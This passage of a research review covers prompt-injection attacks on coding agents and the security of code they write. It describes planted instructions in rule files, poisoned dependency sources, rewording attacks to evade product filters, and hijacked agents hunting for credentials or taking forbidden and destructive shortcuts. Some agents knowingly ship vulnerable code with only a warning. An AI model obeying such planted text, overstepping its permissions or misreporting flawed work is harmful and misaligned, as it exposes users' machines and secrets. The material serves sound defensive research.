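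Owners checking their workflows for untrusted text need to look at what the agent fetches as well as what is in the prompt. Aikido, a security company, warns about workflows that insert untrusted text directly into the prompt. The issue-sorting workflow in Anthropic's repository was vulnerable even though it inserted only the issue's number and the agent then fetched the text with a tool.

### Safer arrangements and their costs

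Microsoft recommends the "Agents Rule of Two", which says a workflow should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. An agent that sorts issues filed by strangers easily ends up with all three, since it reads the issue, holds an API key for the model, and posts a label or a reply.

A read-only GitHub token prevents a hijacked agent from using that token to change code or issues. It also prevents the agent from applying labels or opening pull requests, so the owner needs a separate step to act on its answer. The model key, which Microsoft's researchers extracted, is still on the runner. Microsoft therefore advises using a different key for each workflow and watching for unusual use, which would at least make a theft easier to notice and contain.

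Withholding all secrets from outside contributions is safer, and GitHub already does this for pull requests from forks. But an agent that needs a secret model key can't run on those pull requests, so they get no automatic review. An owner who wants them reviewed automatically may be tempted to choose a trigger that restores access to the secrets.

A project can instead run the agent only on branches that members have reviewed, or only for people it trusts. According to Google's advisory, the owner can simply declare the folder trusted for pull requests from trusted collaborators. A member has to read contributions from anyone else before the agent does, which takes time and defeats much of the purpose of automatic sorting. The member also has to read the raw text, because the normal view may hide instructions, as it did in the attack on Copilot.

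Guan recommends listing the few tools an agent may use instead of those it may not. Such a list takes work to maintain, and Google warns that some workflows may fail silently under its corrected version until their owners adjust the list. A permitted command can also do more than expected. RyotaK found that a command for viewing GitHub issues could send data to an outside server, so Anthropic had to write a wrapper that checks how the agent uses it.

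Splitting a workflow into isolated jobs, as OpenAI did, lets a project keep agents that read strangers' text away from its more powerful tokens. This complicates the workflow, and the later job still has to treat the earlier job's output as untrusted. Telling the agent that issues and comments are never instructions is much easier, but Microsoft presents this only as an extra layer that blocks simple attacks.

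RyotaK advises against letting strangers start Claude Code, even in workflows with few permissions. By June 2026, RyotaK had reported to Anthropic around 50 flaws that let an attacker bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands. A project that follows this advice has to sort outsiders' issues by hand or with a simpler program.

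## Experiments on how often shipped agents are hijacked

Researchers have run thousands of attacks on shipped coding agents. The headline success rates range from almost zero to 84%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the attacks, the settings and the definition of success.

### How researchers build a test

In most tests, researchers take a real open-source project or write a small one. They plant something in it that an attacker could plausibly have put there, such as an instruction in a rule file or an altered list of dependencies. They then give the agent an ordinary request that doesn't mention security and leave it to work alone.

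The agent runs in a container or virtual machine, where a successful attack does no real damage. The researchers usually supply fake secrets for the agent to steal and their own server to receive them. They reset everything before the next run, because anything left over from one attack could change the result of another.

Careful studies score agents on what they did, not what they said, because an agent may announce a command and never run it, or report a successful setup after installing malware. The evidence can be a log of commands, a list of installed packages or the requests that reached a fake server. A fake secret arriving at the server shows that the whole attack worked, while a command log shows only that an action started.

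An agent that refused every request would get a perfect security score, so a test also needs projects with nothing wrong in them. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, included only a few such projects and got no false warnings.

### What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate depends on which runs the researchers include. In one part of *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), attacks succeeded in 44.7% of the runs in which the user asked the agent to run a project's tests. The rate was 51.3% among the runs in which the agent opened the poisoned file. The lower figure is more useful for estimating a user's risk, and the higher one for judging how the agent handles malicious material after reading it.

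The same agent can also behave differently in two identical runs, which makes small tests unreliable. Suppose an attack succeeds in 6 of 10 runs. The best single estimate is 60%, but the rate over thousands of runs could be quite different. A common way to express this uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval, which is calculated as follows:

- The center is (0.6 + 1.96² ÷ 20) ÷ (1 + 1.96² ÷ 10), or about 0.57.
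- The half-width is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 10 + 1.96² ÷ 400) ÷ (1 + 1.96² ÷ 10), or about 0.26.
- The interval therefore runs from about 0.31 to 0.83.

If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true rate. With 60 successes in 100 runs, the interval narrows to about 0.50 to 0.69. It accounts only for chance variation between runs, so better wording from the attacker or a different project could produce a rate well outside it.

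### AIShellJack: the first large test

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes AIShellJack, the framework used in the test of Cursor and Copilot mentioned earlier. Its 314 attacks came from a public library that companies use to check whether their security software detects intruders. The researchers rewrote each one as a plain-language instruction and hid it in a rule file, which developers often download to tell an agent how to write code. They then asked the editor to refactor a project according to the rules, and recorded its commands for up to three minutes.

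When Cursor selected the model automatically, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. On one TypeScript project, attacks succeeded much more often in Cursor than in Copilot, even with the same model. With Claude Sonnet 4, the rate was 69.1% in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 76.8% in Cursor and 41.1% in Copilot.

The range of 41% to 84% covers actions of very different severity. Attacks that only gathered information about the machine, such as listing its environment variables, succeeded 91.1% of the time when Cursor chose the model. The category for sending data out had only nine attacks, of which 55.6% succeeded. A program scored the results by comparing the commands that ran with those the attacker wanted, and it counted some partial matches as successes. The researchers checked 339 results by hand and found that the program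 had scored 99.1% of them correctly, and that about 90% of the successful attacks had completed the intended action.

The hijacked agents also solved problems for the attacker. One searched the whole disk for cloud credentials, then narrowed the search to the folder where they were more likely to be. Liu and colleagues point out that an agent adjusts its approach and keeps trying in an unfamiliar environment, where a traditional malicious script would often fail.

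In a smaller test of 20 attacks on Cursor, 15 to 19 succeeded whichever version of the user's request the researchers used. The framing of the planted text mattered far more, with successes ranging from 0 to 19. Success rates therefore depend partly on the attacker's skill. The researchers also planted their text in a rule file, which agents are supposed to follow, so the attacks were more likely to succeed.

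Liu and colleagues doubt that restricting terminal commands would solve the problem. They changed the planted text so that Cursor would put the harmful action in the project's own code. In 277 of 314 runs, Cursor wrote a file containing potentially malicious code. A user could then have triggered the attack by running the program.

### Poisoned setup instructions

Setting up a project usually means installing packages, which are software written by other people. A package can run code as soon as someone installs it, so an attacker who controls which package the agent installs can take over the machine without putting malicious code in the project.

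Bagmar and Saraf tested this in June 2026 with twelve scenarios that altered only ordinary project files, such as the README or the list of dependencies. They tested nine combinations of four harnesses and seven models, counting Cursor's automatic model choice as one model. They asked the agent to read the project's files, install everything and check that it worked.

The researchers counted an attack as caught only if the agent avoided or reported the problem before installing anything. A warning after installation counted as a failure, since the attacker's code could already have run. They scored agents mainly by which packages were on the machine at the end and where those packages came from.

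The table shows the results summed over all nine combinations. One scenario appears twice because the researchers tried it with both a local and an external address.

| What was wrong | Runs in which the agent caught it |
|---|---|
| Obviously misspelled package name | 268 of 270 |
| Swapped or missing letters in the project's dependency file | 270 of 270 |
| Real name with small changes, mostly to its punctuation | 217 of 270 |
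| Misspelled name with an innocent-sounding explanation | 234 of 270 |
| Two project files that disagree about a name | 90 of 90 |
| Hundreds of misspelled names in one list | 44 of 90 |
| Extra download source that also offers a fake copy of a public package | 55 of 90 |
| Untrusted source at a local address | 17 of 90 |
| Untrusted source at an external address | 30 of 90 |
| Untrusted source named inside the dependency list | 25 of 90 |
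| Build settings that redirect downloads | 30 of 90 |
| Version with a known vulnerability | 0 of 270 |
| Wrong package suggested by an error message | 90 of 90 |

Overall, the agents caught about 89% of the bad names but only 35% of the bad sources. Bagmar and Saraf suggest that models have learned about misspelled packages from security advisories, whereas many companies legitimately use an extra download source. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. If so, agents can spot a trick that often works on people but often fail to question a setting that looks like normal company practice.

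Results differed widely between combinations of agent and model. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught every attack except the vulnerable versions. Cursor caught only 2 of 30 slightly altered names, while Codex missed at most one of the 30 with any of its models. A smaller model was sometimes safer than a larger one from the same company, so choosing a more capable model doesn't guarantee better protection.

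Installing a vulnerable version is a weaker example of hijacking, because the project specified that version and the user asked the agent to install what the project needed. The flaw may also do no harm until someone exploits it. This is closer to agents writing insecure code, although a warning would still have been useful. Only Opus 4.8 gave one, after installation, in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI.

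#### Changing only the harness

Opus 4.8 caught the untrusted local source in all 10 runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 runs on the same project in Copilot CLI. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Claude Code was not always safer, however. When the untrusted source was at an external address, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught none of the attacks in 10 runs in Claude Code but all of them in 10 runs in Copilot CLI. A security rating for the model alone would therefore have been wrong for one of the two products.

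Bagmar and Saraf attribute Claude Code's advantage in the local case to a pause before each command, which gives the model a chance to refuse suspicious ones. They attribute Copilot's advantage in the external case to security advice in its built-in instructions. Neither explanation is well established, because the harnesses differ in many ways and the researchers didn't test those differences separately. The pause is a particularly doubtful explanation, since the runs were headless and nobody was there to answer an approval prompt.

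The local case is also ambiguous because an agent can reasonably assume that a source on the user's own machine is a developer's private copy. The researchers left this scenario out of another experiment for that reason. But the package contained code to collect information from the machine, and when Opus refused, it had usually unpacked the package and found that code. The external case isn't ambiguous in this way, so it is clearer evidence that the harness matters.

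#### Checks before installation

Advice in the user's request helped only with the problem it named, so the user had to know which danger to mention. In this part of the study, the three Codex models never caught the source hidden in the dependency list without advice. The most specific advice about untrusted sources raised the detection rate to 93%, but all three models still installed a vulnerable version every time. In a separate test, advice about versions raised Sonnet 4.6's score for avoiding vulnerable versions from 2 of 10 to 10 of 10.

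In one test, Sonnet installed a malicious package in all 10 runs, then identified it every time when the user casually asked afterwards whether anything looked wrong. The package had already run by then, so identifying it could only help the user limit the damage.

The researchers also wrote a small program that checks each installation command before Claude Code runs it and blocks any that involve suspicious package names, unknown sources or versions with known flaws. It caught 10 of the 11 scenarios, missing only the error-message scenario, which every agent had caught without help. This result probably overstates how well it would work in practice, because the researchers designed it for these scenarios and no attacker tried to get around it. The program also doesn't cover every way of installing a package. False alarms seem manageable, since its name and source checks flagged only 5 of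 the 1,000 most popular Python packages.

This kind of check doesn't depend on a model detecting something odd, so it should behave the same way in every run. This is an advantage over better prompts, even if the success rate turns out lower.

### The user's task and wording

*Beyond the Payload* examines what the user asks the agent to do. It comes from a different group than *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, though both lead authors are named Zhu. The researchers planted code that would send data to an attacker in 20 real projects, then ran Codex 0.130.0 with GPT-5.4 a total of 1,920 times. They counted an attack as successful when the data reached their server.

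| Request | Attack success rate | Runs in which the agent warned the user |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install and start the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

In most of these tasks the malicious code was in a test file, so running the tests could trigger it without the agent being persuaded of anything. The study's breakdown of 159 such runs implies that in about 12 of the successful attacks the agent never opened the file. A developer who ran the tests by hand would also have triggered the code. The agent could have done better by reading the file first, but it mostly treated test files as something to run and setup files as something to inspect.

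The wording of the request mattered much less. The researchers wrote three alternatives to a neutral request, based on real requests from social media. Attacks succeeded in 25.8% of runs with the neutral wording, 21.1% with chatty and vague wording, 20.5% with very short wording, and 26.5% with hurried wording full of typing errors. Only the very short requests differed from the neutral ones by more than chance would easily explain, and that result is fairly weak because the researchers made three comparisons.

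The paper gives two conflicting explanations for why short requests lower the risk of hijacking. One is that a short request makes the agent explore the project more thoroughly and discover the poisoned files. The other is that the agent does less work and stops before reaching them. The evidence favors the second. After short requests, the agent warned no more often than after longer ones and completed fewer tasks. In the paper's example, it ran two test commands instead of six. A developer would gain little by writing shorter requests, because the lower risk comes with less finished work.

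This is compatible with the AIShellJack result. A test with 20 attacks couldn't reliably detect a difference of five percentage points, so both studies suggest that ordinary variation in wording has at most a small effect.

Adding security rules to the agent's instructions increased the share of runs with warnings from 10.5% to 14.8%, but the attack success rate barely changed, from 22.6% to 22.3%. Zhu and colleagues explain that the warning often came too late to stop the code.

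They also tested other products without added instructions. GPT-5.4 had an attack success rate of 22.6% in Codex but 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source agent, which again suggests that the harness affects the rate. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, at 6.6%. That figure may be misleading because the study's records show no completed tasks in those 610 runs. Either the measurement of completed tasks failed, or Claude Code got so little done that it seldom reached the malicious code.

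### A bare harness compared with Codex and Claude Code

A commercial harness might protect a model better than a minimal one. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using attacks hidden in error messages from a service the agent was testing. For each model, the researchers tried ten harmful actions 15 times in mini-SWE-agent, the minimal research harness described earlier, and again in a commercial product.

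| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Commercial product |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 84.7% | 61.3% in Codex |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | 58.7% in Claude Code |

Both products lowered the rate considerably but unevenly. Attempts to change file permissions or add a new login key never succeeded in either product, while attempts to collect the machine's network address or delete the agent's history always did. When the researchers reworded three mostly blocked attacks, the new versions succeeded in 33% to 73% of attempts. The products seem to have reacted partly to alarming words, which an attacker can avoid.

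Fu and colleagues state that both products ran in their default configurations and could execute commands and reach local services without human approval. For Codex, this doesn't match OpenAI's documentation, which says that commands have no network access by default. The researchers also say they used the closest available permission settings, so it is safer to read their results as hijacking rates for unattended agents than for the products as installed.

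### The newest products

The most recent versions had the lowest rates. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested Claude Code with Opus 5.5, Codex CLI with GPT-6.1 Sol, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model in October 2026, with permission prompts turned off. It gave the agents four kinds of opportunity to overstep: a forbidden route around a refused request, a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction to send an access token elsewhere, and a recommendation to install an invented package.

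In 90 runs, a filter stood between the agent and the service it was using. The agents tried to cross a boundary in five of these runs, all with OpenCode, and the filter blocked every attempt. In 60 runs without the filter, Codex crossed a boundary twice and OpenCode twice. On the study's main measure, Claude Code did not cross or try to cross a boundary in any of its 60 runs. Zero in 60 is encouraging, but the 95% Wilson interval extends to about 6%, and an attacker can often try more than once.

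Dhuri also tested whether a file of rules in the repository would stop the agents. The agents tried to cross in three filtered runs without the file and two with it, which is far too few to show an effect. A script error prevented most of the unfiltered comparison runs.

Newer models probably resist planted instructions better, but these studies can't show by how much, even though the reported rates fell from 84% to nearly zero in a little over a year. Liu and colleagues put carefully framed text in a file that the agent was supposed to obey, whereas Dhuri mostly used documentation, comments and data, and didn't try to find the most persuasive wording. Only 45 of Dhuri's 180 boundary runs contained a planted instruction to send the token. The tests from June to October 2026 also found high rates for some attacks on models released in the previous year or so.

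### Tested settings and shipped defaults

The table lists the approval setting behind the main results. The rows use different attacks and different measures, so they don't rank the products.

| Study | Agent | Model | Approval setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Cursor 1.2.2 | Chosen by Cursor | All commands ran automatically | 66.9% to 84.1% of attacks succeeded |
| Liu and colleagues | Copilot in Visual Studio Code 1.102 | Claude Sonnet 4; Gemini 2.5 Pro | All commands ran automatically | 52.2%; 41.1% succeeded |
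| Bagmar and Saraf | Claude Code 2.1.170 | Opus 4.8; Sonnet 4.6; Haiku 4.5 | Headless; permissions unclear | Missed the external source in 0, 10 and 10 of 10 runs |
| Bagmar and Saraf | Copilot CLI 1.0.60 | Opus 4.8; Sonnet 4.6 | Commands ran automatically | Missed it in 0 of 10 runs with each model |
| Bagmar and Saraf | Codex CLI; Cursor 3.6.31 | Three OpenAI models; chosen by Cursor | Commands ran automatically | Missed it in all 10 runs with each model |
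| Zhu and colleagues | Codex 0.130.0 | GPT-5.4 | Full automation | 22.6% succeeded without added instructions |
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | Full automation | 6.6% succeeded, with no completed tasks recorded |
| Fu and colleagues | Codex; Claude Code | GPT-5.4-mini; Sonnet 4.5 | No human approval | 61.3%; 58.7% succeeded |
| Dhuri | Claude Code 2.1.307 | Opus 5.5 | Prompts off | 0 of 60 runs crossed or tried to |
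| Dhuri | Codex CLI 0.163.0 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Prompts and sandbox off | 2 of 60 runs |
| Dhuri | OpenCode 1.19.3 | DeepSeek model | Prompts off | 7 of 60 runs |

None of these studies clearly tested a product as a developer would first use it. Bagmar and Saraf write that their runs used default settings, but they also describe options that made commands run automatically. The results apply most directly to people who let an agent work without approval. That group is large. Anthropic found in mid-2026 that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks.

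For other users, the effect of the default settings depends on the attack. Copilot normally asked before running a terminal command, so a user could have refused the commands in AIShellJack. If users approved them as often as Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command, the 52.2% rate would fall only to about 45%. Developers protecting their own machines would probably refuse more often, but nobody has measured how much more.

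Codex's default sandbox would make a bigger difference to the attacks in *Beyond the Payload*, because those attacks had to send data to an outside server and the sandbox blocks this unless the user approves an exception. The malicious code could still run and change files in the project. The 22.6% rate is therefore probably much too high for data theft from a default Codex installation, though it may be a fair estimate of how often the code would start.

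Poisoned setup instructions are harder for the defaults to stop. Installing packages requires network access, so Codex would ask the user for approval, but the user has just requested the installation and has little reason to refuse. If the dependency list contains the untrusted source, the install command looks normal. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent install dependencies that the project already declares, so its classifier might allow the same command. No experiment here tested that classifier against these attacks, an important gap now that auto mode is the default.

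*HarnessSecurity-Bench* still provides the best evidence on the effect of settings, which found that attacks succeeded much more often with automatic approval on. A realistic estimate of how often attacks succeed against users who keep the approval prompts would require testing real developers, with attacks mixed into work they want to finish, because a simulated user who approved everything would give nearly the same result as turning the prompts off.

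## Experiments on the security of the code that agents write

The attacks in the last section needed someone to plant something in a project, but an agent can also write a vulnerable program without an attacker, when a user asks for a feature and doesn't mention security. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) points out that an agent building a whole web application decides how it handles logins, checks input and chooses libraries, often without anyone reading the relevant code. In this way of working, called vibe coding, the user describes what the software should do, tries the result and leaves the code to the agent.

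The defaults that matter here are the harness's standing instructions to the model and whether anything reviews the finished code.

In a well-known earlier test by the security company Veracode, 45% of the code samples failed security checks, and newer and larger models did no better (recounted in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, 2026). The experiments below use later models and give them whole projects to work on.

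### Testing function and security together

A good test of generated code checks both function and security. If the user asked for a program that imports archives of documents, the functional check imports an ordinary archive and confirms that the documents appear. The security check imports an archive designed to write files outside the program's folder and confirms that the program prevents this. Researchers count code as successful only if it passes both checks, since a program that does nothing would pass every security check.

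Many studies instead use a scanner that searches the code's text for risky patterns. This takes much less effort, but these patterns can also appear in harmless code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) describes an early version of one detector that flagged ordinary import statements as a file-access flaw, inflating the count for that class about 150-fold. A scanner can also miss a flaw caused by missing code, such as when a program doesn't check that a customer is viewing their own invoice.

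In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) started from a public collection of vulnerabilities and found that many of its security tests inspected the code's text, so a vulnerable program could sometimes pass by containing the right comment. Five security experts rewrote the tests to attack the running program. They accepted a new test only if it failed on the original vulnerable code and passed on the repaired code. The test also had to fail when they pasted the lines of the repair into the vulnerable code as comments.

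Passing such a test shows only that the attacks in it didn't work, so the rates below may overstate how secure the code is.

### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

The benchmark contains 150 vulnerabilities, of which 115 come from the public CVE catalogue and 35 are Java cases that the experts built from flaws in their companies' code. For each one, Wu and colleagues removed the affected code and asked an agent to write it again from a description of what it should do. The description never mentioned security. The researchers made three tasks from each vulnerability, one replacing a function, one a whole file and one a large part of the project, for 450 in total.

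Five models ran in Claude Code 2.1.143, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex 0.154.0. Both products kept their default instructions and tools, but the agents had no user to consult and no network access. They had one attempt at each task.

The agents' code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but it both worked and passed the security tests in only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5's code did both most often, at 25.1%, just ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol's at 24.7%. About 64% of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts worked but were vulnerable, and a user who checked only that the feature worked would have accepted them.

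More testing by an agent doesn't necessarily make its code more secure if the tests check only that the feature works. In one task, Kimi K3 rebuilt a service for importing files, wrote 33 checks and fixed a bug that they exposed. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests because an uploaded file could control which kinds of object the program created.

The agents did best on memory safety, where 34.3% of attempts were both functional and secure. These flaws often come from a missing check next to the line being written, which a careful programmer would include anyway. The rate was 18.3% for access control and 0.7% for flaws that reveal information to the wrong people. To avoid revealing information, the agent has to work out who should see what, because that isn't in the description. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents secure code as a side effect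 of writing it well, without anticipating how someone might attack it. The results fit that explanation but don't rule out others.

In a second round, Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's combined rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and two other models gained 15 to 17 percentage points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only about one. The share of working code hardly changed. The gains mean that much of the original failure wasn't due to a lack of ability, at least for three of the four models retested.

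The three-quarters rate of insecure code cannot be generalized to all agent-written code, because every task comes from a place where earlier developers made a security mistake, and the selection favored complicated fixes in large projects. Some agents also appeared to reproduce the original project's code from memory, including its vulnerability. Claude Fable 5 did this most often, and it lost some other attempts because Anthropic's safety system refused the request.

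*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar figure from a separate benchmark, SecureVibeBench, where the best combination of agent and model wrote correct and secure code in 23.8% of 105 C and C++ tasks. Those tasks also come from historical vulnerabilities, so the similarity between the two results doesn't remove the selection problem.

### Copying flaws from existing code

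Most professional programming adds to an existing project, and agents are supposed to follow that project's conventions. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents also copy the project's security flaws. The researchers gave agents the same task in two versions of a project that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure.

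The more realistic of their two experiments used 20 tasks from five established C and C++ projects. In each task, the agent had to fill in a missing piece of code where a memory error had once occurred. The researchers edited similar code elsewhere in the project so that it either included the necessary safety check or left it out. They then built the program with the agent's code and ran it on an input known to trigger the original error. Each model attempted each version of each task five times.

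All five models wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure. The drop ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points and averaged 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. The other models were GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The Claude and GLM models ran in Claude Code 2.1.228 and the OpenAI models in Codex 0.147.0.

In the other experiment, GLM 5.3, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to write 96 new web services in a folder that already held up to five others. The new service didn't depend on its neighbors, so the agent had no need to read them. Compared with an empty folder, insecure neighbors lowered the share of correct and secure services by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure neighbors raised it by 4.4. The difference between secure and insecure neighbors was 7.8 points, compared with 35.4 in the C and C++ projects. The effect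 is probably larger in those projects because the agent has to study the surrounding code to complete the task.

Agents mostly copied flaws that were relevant to the new code. When the flaws in neighboring code were of a kind that the new service couldn't have, they made little consistent difference. This suggests that the agents were using the old code as a template, not becoming less careful in general because the project was carelessly written.

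#### Instructions that change the effect

Sun and colleagues tried adding different instructions in the C and C++ projects. Telling the agents to follow the project's structure and style, as many developers routinely do, widened the gap to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them not to bring in bugs from existing code, or giving them a general reminder about security, narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points. With the general reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in every run when the neighboring code was secure, and in 68% of runs when it was insecure.

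In the web services, the warning about existing bugs also reduced the benefit of secure neighboring code. The agents seem to have relied less on all existing code, whether or not it was secure. Repairing the flawed code first would avoid this trade-off, but the developer has to know about the flaws.

#### Asking the agent to check its own work

The researchers then took vulnerable code from the C and C++ experiment and asked the agent that wrote it whether the code contained any bugs. On average, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases (75.8% for GPT-6 Astra, 69.7% for GLM 5.3 and 64.2% for Opus 5.5). When the researchers separately asked why the agent had written the code that way, 76.5% of the answers cited another part of the project with a similar flaw.

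Agents rarely mentioned the problem without being asked. Opus 5.5 raised it in its final message in 11.8% of vulnerable cases and Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three models never did. A developer could therefore learn a good deal by asking the agent one extra question, which is not part of the default workflow.

The question's usefulness in practice is less certain. Sun and colleagues asked it only about code they knew to be vulnerable, so the 69.9% doesn't measure how often agents would wrongly report vulnerabilities in secure code. Each model also answered the question for at most 60 pieces of code, all from the same 20 tasks.

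### Applications that people have put online

Benchmarks use preset tasks, so they can't show what ends up on the public internet. For *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) looked for finished applications on GitHub. They started with 74,800 repositories containing traces of Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds web applications from descriptions. They kept 9,041 in which an agent had made the first commit and contributed at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. Of these, 984 were web applications still online, and the researchers examined a random sample of 200.

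Four automated audits of each application produced 11,150 reports, which the researchers reduced to 2,125 possible flaws by merging duplicates. An agent checked whether each could be exploited and kept 1,287. Two of the researchers then independently reviewed those, using the code and the live site, and counted the 1,186 that both considered exploitable.

Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one flaw, and the researchers rated about two thirds of the flaws high or critical. Broken access control, where users can see or change things they shouldn't, was the most common problem and affected 64% of the applications.

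To check for missed flaws, two outside researchers audited 20 repositories without seeing the study's results and found no others. The procedure also found 95.7% of the known flaws in a deliberately vulnerable training application. The count therefore seems fairly reliable for these 200 applications. But the 91% figure covers only public applications that agents wrote almost entirely by themselves, and the selection depended on agents having labelled their commits. The study also doesn't record which settings each owner used.

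Just over half of the flaws (55.5%) violated a security requirement that the user had never stated, such as checking input on the server. Others came from temporary shortcuts. In one application, the agent left a note to add password checking later, and the site went online logging users in without it. In another 8.4% of cases, the agent weakened a protection while fixing a visible error.

#### Replaying the mistakes

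Deng and colleagues then took 70 of the projects' flaws, restored the code to the point just before the agent introduced each one, and asked an agent for the same feature again. The baseline was a default harness with GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range model, and a short request like one a beginner might write. Each row below covers 210 runs with one change to the baseline.

| Change | Runs in which the flaw returned |
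|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Ask for code that is ready for production | 11.0% |
| Give the agent a security-hardening skill | 11.9% |
| Ask for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Ask the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Use the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.2% |
| Use the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.5% |
| Give detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

The effect of the detailed instructions is surprising because they asked for the same feature. Based on the agents' records, Deng and colleagues think the agents followed the specification more literally and used less of their own judgment about security. A user who copies technical requirements they don't understand could get less secure code than one who describes the goal in plain words.

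Asking for a review helped much less than one might expect from the 69.9% in the previous experiment. Sun and colleagues asked a separate question after the agent had finished, while Deng and colleagues included the request in the original prompt. Recognizing a flaw is also easier than fixing it. In 90 of the 434 runs in which a flaw returned, the agent acknowledged the risk but still delivered the vulnerable code, often with a warning or comment instead of a fix.

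### Built-in security review

A harness can make that extra check part of its workflow, but Claude Code doesn't do so by default. According to Anthropic's *Automated Security Reviews in Claude Code*, the user has to run the /security-review command or set up automatic reviews of pull requests. Anthropic's *Catch security issues as Claude writes code* describes a plugin that reviews code during a session, which the user has to install. The plugin only does pattern matching after each edit, then runs a further check at the end of each turn.

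#### What reviewing agents catch

In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested agentic code review on 265 real changes to nine large C, C++ and Rust projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Nearly all had introduced a vulnerability that was later reported and fixed. The researchers paired each change with a repaired version. A different group, also led by a Yang, ran the test of permission reviewers described earlier.

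The agents received the change and the rest of the project but no hint about the flaw, and they got credit only for explaining its actual cause. The eight models each found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the 265 vulnerabilities. Grok 4.6 in Claude Code found the most, but its lead over GLM 5.3 and Opus 5.5, also in Claude Code, and GPT-6 Sol in Codex was not statistically significant. Together, the eight models found all but 23 of the vulnerabilities.

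In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. A developer might then fix the wrong thing and assume the flaw was gone. Strict scoring also kept the researchers from counting false detections in repaired code. If they had given credit for naming the right file, they would have counted about three quarters of those reviews, instead of none, as detecting a vulnerability that was no longer there.

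The agents may still have raised false alarms, because the study didn't check whether their other findings were correct. The judge was Opus 5.5, one of the language models being tested. It agreed with a second model on 96.9% of non-empty reviews of vulnerable code, and human checks mostly supported it where the two differed.

Tools made for security had mixed results. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's Codex Security plugin found 47.5%, compared with 55.8% for ordinary Codex, mainly because the plugin more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Opus 5.5's rate by 7.7 points on the cases it completed, at about ten times the typical cost.

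#### What Claude Code's review leaves out

*How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the /security-review command in Claude Code 2.1.251. With Opus 5, the command found 85 of 108 vulnerabilities in 20 web applications. Snyk Code, a conventional scanner, found 89, and the two together found 101.

The command's built-in prompt instructs the model to ignore denial-of-service flaws, including inputs that make a text search run almost endlessly. It also instructs the model to report open redirects and prototype pollution only when it is extremely confident. In an open redirect, a link on a trusted site sends visitors to an address that an attacker chose. In prototype pollution, an attacker changes properties that many JavaScript objects share. The prompt describes sites built with React or Angular as generally protected against injected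 scripts unless the code uses certain unsafe functions.

The command found nine of the 20 vulnerabilities in the first three classes. When the researchers replaced its prompt with a general audit prompt, the same model found 16. The two prompts performed almost equally on other kinds of flaw. This is good evidence that the command's instructions caused most of the misses, although the researchers ran each prompt only once, about a month apart.

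The exclusions are a reasonable way to limit false alarms, since developers may stop reading a review full of doubtful warnings. In the test, about three quarters of the command's findings matched a known vulnerability. But a user who sees a clean result has no reason to suspect that the review skipped whole classes of flaws. The published prompt also excludes vulnerabilities in outdated libraries, although according to Anthropic's help page the review checks third-party packages for known issues.

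The prompt also limits the review to new changes and excludes comments on existing problems. Given what Sun and colleagues found, this is a significant gap, because the review may catch a copied flaw but leaves the original in place for the agent to copy again.

All the researchers work for Snyk, which sells the scanner in the comparison. They also used AI models to plant some of the vulnerabilities. The effect of changing the prompt is less open to bias than the ranking, because it was measured by comparing Claude Code with itself.

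### People write insecure code too

None of the results so far shows that agents write less secure code than people. Wu and colleagues chose tasks where earlier code had failed, so the earlier code would score zero on their security tests. Sun and colleagues compared agents only with themselves. Deng and colleagues print industry figures beside their own, including a rate of 3.74% for broken access control, but warn against a direct comparison because the methods and applications differ so much. An equally thorough audit of 200 small sites that people built in a week might also find flaws in most of them.

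Two observational studies do compare agents with people, and they point in opposite directions.

| | What it compared | Result |
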